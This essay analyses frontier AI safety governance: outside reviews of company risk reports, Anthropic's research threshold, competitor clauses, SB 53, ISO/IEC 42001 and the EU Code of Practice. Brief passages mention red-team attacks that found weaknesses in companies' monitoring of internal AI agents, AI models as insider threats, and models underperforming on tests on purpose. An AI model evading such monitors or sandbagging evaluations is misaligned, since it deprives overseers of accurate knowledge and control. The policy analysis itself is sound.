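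Both reviews relied partly on what had happened since the model's release. In March, METR said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about a model that is already out, but it cannot help a company decide whether to release a new one, and it does not exist for a model the company never releases.

Reviewers have worked on very different terms. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model, worked unpaid, and let Anthropic edit its summary. METR said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic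 removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, a veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, because readers would not normally see a review that a company had blocked. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future.

Some outside reviewers have gone beyond reading a company's arguments and tested its safeguards. According to METR's *Updates* page, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A successful attack shows that a safeguard has a weakness, regardless of what the company has written about it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March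 2026)*, which assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside the four companies.

### Has Anthropic crossed its research threshold?

This question now matters for external review as well as safeguards. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in its August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

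METR had much better access this time, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. It published a second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, but readers cannot check much of its reasoning.

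In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. By her account, METR found that Anthropic's capabilities had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

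Her interpretation is plausible, but the policy uses a slightly different comparison. Anthropic requires a doubling relative to both its expected rate of progress and the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. If the year to October 2025 was unusually slow, a doubling since then might not be enough, but if AI was already speeding up research that year, the true acceleration is more than double. Outsiders would need to see more of the redacted evidence to settle this.

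Anthropic also revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date that the August report covers. It explained that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. That reason is sensible, but Anthropic had to interpret a rule that could impose costs on it, and it chose the narrower interpretation.

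### A pause that depends on competitors

Under the AI Act, a provider whose product lacks a required property may have to withdraw it, whatever its competitors do. Crossing a capability threshold usually leads to stronger safeguards, and to a pause if they are not ready. Normally only the company itself can enforce a voluntary pause, and a pause hurts the company most when competitors keep going. Anthropic's February 2026 redesign of its policy shows how much weight a company can give to that harm.

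Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its biology tests had become ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. For example, the research institute RAND has described a security level meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, and called it "currently not possible". A company that had promised to reach that level before continuing might have to stop indefinitely.

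Anthropic's collective-action argument is that a careful developer that pauses alone lets the least careful ones set the pace and loses its ability to do safety research. The company therefore promises to match its recommendations for the industry only in certain situations. In the table, "highly capable" means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
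|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay as needed |
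| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic also doesn't have to delay if it can't tell how safe its competitors are, whereas under its 2025 policy, uncertainty about a model's abilities led to more protection. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations, but it doesn't commit to one.

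The collective-action argument also requires that one developer's pause would raise the risk from the others enough to cancel the benefit. Suppose three companies each add a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. If one stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from about 3% to about 2%, so pausing alone still helps. It would not help if the risk from the other two rose to 1.5% each, whether because they took over the first company's customers and staff or because they lost research that had been making them safer. Effects like these are possible, but Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of their size.

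Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, began with a rather negative view of the redesign and became more positive. They point out that the old promise was always conditional. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version of the policy widened the exception to cover a competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

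In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why, which is the option they prefer. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have had such serious consequences.

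Williams and Freund take the objections seriously. A real pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed governments to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies deployment won't have the same effect. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the promise was binding. Other companies may copy the retreat without copying the Risk Reports. And if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation than it has.

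They also suggest that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. This criticism is hard to answer with the collective-action argument, since neither measure would let a competitor get far ahead. OpenAI's delay of Astra is some evidence that a developer can withstand stopping on its own for a few weeks, but not that it could withstand stopping for a year.

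One of their reasons for reassurance has since weakened. They wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic was not lowering its existing safeguards. By August, according to The Next Web, the company had loosened the biology safeguards on one public model. It had also rewritten its threshold for new weapons. The old threshold covered models that "significantly help" people who might build such weapons, while the new one requires a model to replace scarce experts. According to the August report, Anthropic's models may provide significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

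OpenAI's framework also has a competitor clause, which lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind added similar language about marginal risk in version 3.0 of its framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

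OpenAI's conditions make a sudden collapse in standards less likely, because the company has to keep its standards above those of the weakest developer. They are less effective against gradual decline. If ten adjustments each raised the overall risk by 5%, OpenAI might reasonably judge none of them meaningful, but together they would raise it by 63%.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Competitor clauses and vague wording both make these policies hard for outsiders to enforce. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, measured the problem in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the twelve company policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy got 0% if it did not mention a practice, 50% if it covered the practice moderately well, and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm commitments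 ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median score was 18%. The four areas below had equal weight.

| Area | Lowest score | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% |
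| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 5% | 21% | 41% |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% |

One of the policies' weakest areas was the search for risks that nobody has thought of yet. Nine policies scored zero on this, and none scored more than 10%. No company reached 25% for defining its acceptable level of risk in terms that outsiders could check. Measures against loss of control were also very limited, and mostly consisted of research that the companies hoped to do.

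Checks on the decision-makers were rare. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic promises a roughly annual outside review, but only of whether it followed its procedures. All twelve companies scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, so Anthropic was not unusual in keeping a veto over METR's October review. The companies did better at describing how they decide whether to release a model, with ten scoring at least 50%.

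The SaferAI researchers based these percentages on the practices that companies had described in writing. They did not score whether companies followed those practices or whether the practices were any good, so the percentages do not measure safety. xAI, for instance, had promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. A company could also earn marks for a capability threshold that it had set far too high. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, a version it replaced in February 2026.

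The scores also depend on the choice of benchmark. The criteria come from a risk-management framework whose lead author also worked on the study, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's policy, which came third. A low score partly reflects a demanding standard that the researchers call aspirational. The comparison between companies is more informative because it shows that some have already made commitments that others leave out.

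### Fines for breaking one's own policy

California's SB 53 lets the state enforce some of these promises. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. They must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

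New York's RAISE Act is similar and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines would be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers.

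The duty to report incidents is probably the more robust part of both laws, because a company can't avoid it by writing a weaker policy. The duty to follow one's own framework is easier to evade, since the company writes the framework and a vague promise is hard to break. SaferAI notes that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation in California. The promises that attract the most public attention may also not be the legally binding ones. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, so breaking a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy might not break the law.

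SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is also small for companies of this size. For a developer with $10 billion in annual sales, the AI Act's maximum fine for high-risk systems, 3% of sales, would be $300 million. EU enforcement against the makers of general-purpose models follows separate rules.

Anthropic says its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all relevant developers and decided which safety arguments were adequate. Three proposals in the US Congress would move in that direction, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam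 Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

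## ISO/IEC 42001 and risk-management standards as a bridge

A company can hire an outside auditor to certify how it manages AI without waiting for Congress to pass a law. The auditor checks the company against ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2023. It is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how well a product performs. Both hiring-software vendors and frontier model developers can use it. Because it is written in the general language of risk management, it is an obvious candidate for connecting capability-threshold policies with trustworthy AI frameworks.

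### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

India has adopted the standard word for word, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) gives the full text. An organisation first identifies its context, including the laws that apply to it, the intended purpose of its AI systems and the people they affect. It then decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Senior managers must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide resources.

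Next, the organisation sets criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It identifies its risks, estimates how likely and how serious they are, and compares the results with those criteria. It must also carry out an impact assessment of how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It repeats both assessments at planned intervals and when it plans significant changes.

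The organisation chooses controls to deal with the risks. An annex lists 38 of them, such as recording where training data came from, keeping event logs and giving staff a way to report concerns. The organisation doesn't have to use them all, but it must check its choices against the list and add its own controls where the list falls short. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what it has included and left out. Managers approve whatever risk remains. Internal auditors check whether the organisation follows the standard and its own rules, and whether the management system works in practice. When something goes wrong, the organisation has to correct it and look for the cause.

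Another annex lists suggested objectives, such as fairness, privacy, robustness, safety and transparency, much like a property list. It also lists seven sources of risk, including poor data, faulty hardware and a high level of automation. Dangerous capabilities are not among them, though the annex isn't meant to be exhaustive.

Three other standards offer guidance on parts of this work. ISO 31000 covers risk management in any field and is the source of ISO/IEC 42001's definition of a control. ISO/IEC 23894 applies risk management to AI, and ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, explains how to do an impact assessment.

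### What a certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an outside auditor found that an organisation's management system met the standard, within the scope the organisation chose, but it does not certify that any model is safe.

Several companies with threshold policies have announced ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Amazon's cloud division announced one in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Anthropic announced one for its AI management system in January 2025, but neither certificate shows whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen.

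Process checks still matter because safeguards often fail for mundane reasons. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits, and an audit that checked whether Anthropic's biology classifiers covered every route to the model might have found the gap on its contractor platforms. Anthropic's certification did not prevent the gap, perhaps because those platforms were outside the certificate's scope.

### Translating a threshold policy

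Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observed in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that developers' safety policies generally neither build on nor cite the risk-management literature. Their framework provides most of the missing translation between the policies and that literature. The example in the table is a chatbot that might help someone make a pathogen.

| Threshold policy | Risk management | The chatbot |
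|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Risk identification | A novice follows the chatbot's advice and releases a known pathogen |
| Often left unstated | Risk criteria, or "risk tolerance" | At most a one-in-1,000 chance of a man-made epidemic each year |
| Capability threshold | Key risk indicator, with a threshold value | The troubleshooting score at which the model would make a novice ten times as likely to succeed |
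| Safeguards | Risk treatment | Filters, account checks and protection of the weights |
| Evidence that safeguards work | Key control indicator, with a threshold value | The share of would-be attackers who get no useful help |
| Decision to release | Acceptance of the remaining risk | Managers approve the release and record why |

Companies can use both capability thresholds and risk criteria to decide when to act, but Campos and colleagues distinguish a capability threshold from a risk tolerance. A risk tolerance is the amount of harm that society is willing to accept, preferably stated as a probability and a severity over some period. A capability threshold is only a measurable sign that the risk may be approaching that amount. Most threshold policies define capability thresholds without stating a risk tolerance, so they leave open how good the safeguards must be.

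The framework fills this gap by pairing risk indicators with control indicators. If a model reaches a given value on a risk indicator, its safeguards must reach a given value on the matching control indicator. In a hypothetical example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. Any two of the risk tolerance, the model's capability and the strength of its safeguards determine the third.

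Campos and colleagues describe control indicators for three kinds of measure. Containment indicators concern who could steal or access the model, and deployment indicators concern how easily users can get around its safeguards. The third kind applies to models so capable that a developer needs positive evidence that they will not cause harm. In early 2025, no method could give strong assurance of this for large language models.

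### The chatbot in numbers

Suppose again that 50 people a year try to start an epidemic, and that the chatbot raises each person's chance of success from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. Let b be the share of these people whom the safeguards deny any useful help. The yearly risk is then about

50 × [(1 − b)/10,000 + b/100,000].

Without safeguards, this comes to one in 200. To bring it down to the tolerance of one in 1,000, b has to be at least 89%. If the model were twice as helpful, so that each person who used it had a one-in-5,000 chance, b would have to be about 95%.

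Under a threshold policy, the developer would promise that if the model can significantly help novices, its safeguards will sufficiently minimise the risk. A promise written in risk-management terms would be that if the model scores above a certain level on a troubleshooting test, its safeguards will stop 89% of would-be attackers. The second promise is much easier to check, at least in principle. Testers would have to count the people stopped rather than the prompts blocked, because someone whose first request fails can try again.

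The trouble is that 89% depends on the number of attackers, which nobody knows.

| People who try each year | Share whom the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0% |
| 20 | 56% |
| 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 100% |

Campos and colleagues admit that quantifying the link between capabilities and risk is still difficult. They suggest structured expert surveys, grounded in measurements where possible, but expert estimates can be badly wrong, as the forecasts for the 2025 laboratory trial were.

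Even a rough calculation is useful because it shows people what they disagree about. A critic can argue that the developer should have assumed 100 attackers instead of 50, which is easier than disputing a phrase like "sufficiently minimise".

The pathogen example also fits into ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard requires less of the developer. The developer could write its tolerance into its risk criteria and list misuse by novices in its impact assessment. It would have to add most of the safeguards itself, because none of the 38 controls specifically calls for misuse filters, protection of the weights or tests for dangerous capabilities. If the safeguards then stopped only 60% of attackers, the framework by Campos and colleagues would require the developer to pause development. Under the guidance in ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation whose system misses its documented criteria should reconsider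 or manage the deficiencies, which can include reconsidering the performance requirements themselves. An if-then commitment can therefore lose its most demanding part, the requirement to pause development.

### Who sets the limit

Under ISO/IEC 42001, each organisation sets its own risk criteria. Under its guidance, an AI policy should reflect, among other things, "the amount of risk the organization is willing to pursue or retain". A second developer with the same chatbot might tolerate a risk of one in 100. The unprotected model's risk of one in 200 is within that limit, so this developer would need no safeguards, yet both developers could pass an audit.

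This freedom suits risks that fall mainly on the organisation, such as a failed product, but the harm from an epidemic would fall mostly on other people. Suppose an epidemic would do $1 trillion of damage and wipe out the developer's entire value of $100 billion. Safeguards that cut the yearly risk from one in 200 to one in 1,000 would save the public $4 billion a year on average, but the owners only $400 million. If the safeguards cost $1 billion a year, a company that counted only its own losses would not buy them.

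ISO/IEC 42001 requires both the risk assessment and the impact assessment to consider consequences for individuals and societies, but the company's own managers decide whether those consequences are acceptable.

In other industries, regulators make that decision instead of companies. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic aircraft failures at less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance for AI too, through a democratic process. Until that happens, they recommend that developers publish their own tolerances, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. A regulator would have more authority than a company to choose a tolerance of one in 1,000, but it would be just as uncertain whether a model met it,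 because there is no long record of man-made epidemics to learn from, as there is of aircraft accidents and component failures.

Auditors face a related limit. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI chose a threshold for Astra's coronavirus test, recorded its reasons, ran the test and sent the result to the right committee, without knowing whether the threshold was sensible. Judging the threshold takes specialists in biology and model testing. A company can hire them as well, but an ordinary management-system audit doesn't require them.

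Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can reply that outsiders can supply the missing criteria. The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires an AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and organisations can add any control they need. If a regulator required safeguards that stop 89% of attackers, auditors would have a specific target to check, and companies would already have the staff and records for it. I largely agree, but this means the standard leaves a lot to others. The organisation also decides which demands without legal force its management system will address.

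### Frontier Safety Policies Plus

Standards bodies could write some of these criteria. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025) proposes replacing each company's own capability thresholds with a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model would need before it could do something dangerous. ISO, NIST or CEN-CENELEC would agree on the list, and companies would refer to it in their policies. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, illustrates the idea with the skills a model would need for scheming. In biology, one such skill might be working out why an experiment failed.

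A shared list would let outsiders compare companies on one scale and would leave less room for interpretation in phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance". However, as models improve, more of them will have every skill on the list, which won't by itself show whether they are dangerous. Anthropic had this problem with its biology tests.

To address this, the other half of the proposal would have companies prepare safety cases at set points, such as before further development, internal use and public release. If a model had a listed skill and the company could not show that the model was safe anyway, the company would pause. A weak safety case would also be a reason to strengthen the policy's safeguards. Pistillo acknowledges that safety cases for AI are still closer to best guesses than to the guarantees expected in nuclear power or aviation.

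A more practical objection is that an ISO standard usually takes about three years, so a list begun in early 2025 would be ready in early 2028. OpenAI placed a model at its highest cyber level in 2026, well before that date. Pistillo also considers the objection that experts may never agree on the list, and that it might be easier to define the existing thresholds in more detail. He proposes starting with whatever experts do agree on, through the Frontier Model Forum, and letting the standards bodies finish the work. SERT, a standard for server energy efficiency, is a precedent because it began in an industry consortium. But the Forum's members are the developers, so on this faster route companies would be writing the criteria that are supposed to constrain them.

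### Why Europe wrote its own standard

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 already existed when the Act became law, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that its goals and definitions do not match the Act's requirements, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's research service, gives the reasons in more detail. International AI standards focus on organisations and tend to protect the objectives of those that use AI, while the Act regulates products to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a well-run vendor might still sell a hiring tool that ranks women low.

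The two standards define success differently, although the contrast between them is a little overdrawn, given the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), a draft of what became EN 18286, defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, so a vendor cannot satisfy that definition by meeting its own goals. The draft also compares its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001 and lists no counterpart for two parts: the strategy for complying with the law, and operation and control, which includes monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

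An annex to the draft recommends that providers consult the people a system may affect, including about which risks are acceptable. This comes closest to addressing the problem of harm to outsiders, but it is only a recommendation.

The Joint Research Centre thought some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 worth borrowing, and the draft of EN 18286 adapts its guidance on reporting concerns. According to iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026), ISO/IEC 42001 has also become a European standard itself, with a Slovenian edition published in May 2026. A vendor can therefore use both standards, but following ISO/IEC 42001 does not create a legal presumption that the vendor complies with the Act.

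The draft of EN 18286 covers risk management only if the provider has a separate system that complies with Article 9, and the European standard for such systems is unfinished. EN 18286 helps the chatbot's developer even less, because the Commission's request to the standards bodies left out the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The EU has addressed those duties through a code of practice.

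## How the EU Code of Practice combines the two approaches

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and follow it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Independent experts prepared the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board have since confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for companies whose models carry systemic risk. The chapter's lead authors assumed there would be about five to 15 such companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

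CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the main incentive to sign as a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. But according to the Code's own text, following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show in another way that they meet them.

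The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. The last column of the table below gives the tradition each commitment most resembles. The Code doesn't label its sources, so these classifications are inferences from earlier policies and standards.

| Commitment | Main requirement | Closest origin |
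|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Describe how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | Threshold policies |
| 2. Identification | Assess four specified risks and search for others | Threshold policies for most of the four; trustworthy AI frameworks for much of the search |
| 3. Analysis | Test the model and estimate how likely and how severe each harm is | Risk management, with capability tests from threshold policies |
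| 4. Acceptance | Apply criteria fixed in advance and decide whether to proceed | Capability thresholds joined to risk acceptance criteria |
| 5. Safety | Use safeguards that withstand attack | Threshold policies |
| 6. Security | Protect the model from theft and tampering | Threshold policies |
| 7. Model Report | Justify the decision to the EU's AI Office | Safety cases, with transparency duties from trustworthy AI frameworks |
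| 8. Responsibilities | Divide the work of managing risk within the company | Risk management |
| 9. Incidents | Report serious incidents by set deadlines | Risk management and product safety law |
| 10. Documentation | Keep records and publish some summaries | Accountability and transparency in trustworthy AI frameworks |

### The framework document

Measure 1.1 requires each signatory to write a Safety and Security Framework. Like a threshold policy, the framework sets out levels of risk, the safeguards needed at each level and the process for updating the document. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The forecast gives the signatory a reason to start on safeguards early.

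Under Measure 1.2, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as a stage of training or a change in who can use the model. At a minimum, it carries out a full assessment before putting the model on the EU market. Measure 1.3 requires a review of the framework at least every 12 months after the model's release, or sooner if there is reason to think the framework has become inadequate. The review covers whether the framework still suits the company's models and whether the company has followed it. Each update needs a version number and an explanation of what changed and why. Under Measure 1.4, the company gives an unredacted copy of the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, within five business days of approving it.

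### Four compulsory risks and an open search

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the identification process in Measure 2.1 as having two tracks. One track requires every signatory to assess four "specified systemic risks".

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials much easier or more damaging |
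| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions |

Threshold policies commonly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They cover manipulation less often, because developers disagree about whether to set levels for it. Of the four risks, manipulation is the closest to the concerns of trustworthy AI frameworks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the list makes almost no reference to fundamental rights outside its entry on manipulation.

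On the other track, the company compiles its own list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1, which include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, non-consensual intimate images and harm to the environment. The company then decides which of these risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products built on a model. The company also considers other features, such as how fast the harm could happen, how hard it would be to reverse, and whether it grows with the number of users.

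Appendix 1.3 lists discriminatory bias, unreliable performance and poor explainability, all concerns of trustworthy AI frameworks, as possible sources of systemic risk alongside hacking skill and self-replication. Those frameworks treat fairness as a goal in its own right, but this chapter considers bias only as a possible contributor to systemic risk. The vendor of the hiring tool that ranks women low has no duties under the chapter, which covers models and not the systems built on them. The developer of the underlying model would have to consider whether the model's bias, repeated across thousands of hiring products, could be a systemic risk. The developer might well conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced models, because simpler tools such as spreadsheet formulas can also discriminate.

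For each risk it identifies, the company writes one or more scenarios of how the harm could happen (Measure 2.2). These are the start of a threat model, although the Code uses the term "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity.

### Testing and estimating the risks

Commitment 3 begins with evidence that doesn't depend on the particular model, such as research literature, incident databases and interviews (Measure 3.1). Companies may also survey people affected by models, including vulnerable groups, a method more typical of trustworthy AI frameworks than of threshold policies.

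The company then tests the model (Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3). It must draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as the attackers in its scenarios could, and minimise the risk that the model underperforms on purpose. It must also include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, where SaferAI found the companies' voluntary policies especially weak. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5.

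Independent outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the company must treat the lack of outside tests as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The company uses these results to model how each harm could happen (Measure 3.3) and to estimate its probability and severity (Measure 3.4). An estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate". The Code therefore requires less precision than the framework by Campos and colleagues, and an outsider can't easily check whether an estimate of "moderate" was right.

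Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable public version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules for responsible disclosure, and those rules normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are stronger than those of METR's October review, which Anthropic could have blocked.

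### Tiers, safety margins and the decision to proceed

Under Measure 4.1, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable by using "systemic risk tiers". For each of the four specified risks, these tiers must meet three conditions:

1. The company defines them in terms of model capabilities. It may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics.
2. They are measurable.
3. At least one tier is still above the model.

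The third condition requires a developer to have at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no level above Critical, which Astra reached for cyberattacks. A signatory that used only those levels would have to define another one before it could finish assessing a model at Critical.

The company may use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but only for systemic risks other than the four specified ones. For example, it might judge a risk to public mental health by the share of harmful replies in long conversations.

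Reaching a tier does not automatically block a release. The framework must describe the safeguards needed at each tier, and the company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also justify this method, both for each risk and for the overall systemic risk. Assessing the overall risk matters because individual risks can add up. If a company accepted a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe from each of four independent risks, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 3.9%.

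The company must also add a safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements in the model's abilities, and safeguards that fail. Suppose a company sets a biological tier at 60% on a troubleshooting test. Its staff think skilled outsiders could get six more points out of the model, and new tools could add four before the next assessment. With a margin of ten points, the company would treat a score of 50% as reaching the tier. The Code contains no such figures and only requires the margin to be "appropriate". Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose.

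Measure 4.2 sets the rule for proceeding, which is an if-then commitment in the language of risk management. The company may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or foreseeably soon won't be, then before proceeding it must restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

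The policies of OpenAI and Anthropic include an exception for when a company's competitors are careless, but the measure does not. A company could try to add one through its own acceptance criteria. Google DeepMind's criteria already allow a marginal risk argument, which the Code would require it to justify to the AI Office.

CSET notes that providers set their own level of acceptable risk, though they must approve their frameworks at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. CSET considers it critical that they set the level beforehand, because they then can't adjust it flexibly before a release. This slightly overstates the constraint, since two weeks isn't long and a provider can revise its framework later if it explains why. The better protection is that the AI Office receives every version, so a provider that loosened a tier just before a release would leave a record.

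The AI Office also has no common tier for comparing companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that the Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, while definitions of compliance and safety still depend partly on the providers' own criteria.

### Safeguards and the Model Report

Measure 5.1 requires safety measures that can withstand jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. Its examples include filters, trained refusals and access limited to vetted users.

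The company first specifies which attackers its security measures should stop (Measure 6.1). These must include insiders (AI models as well as staff) and hostile groups without state backing. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Measure 6.2 and Appendix 4 set out the protections, such as encrypting the weights and limiting who can reach them. A model is exempt from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

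The company compiles its evidence in a Model Report, which it must give to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market (Measure 7.7). If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that an interim version contains the main justification. The Code doesn't require the Office's approval before release.

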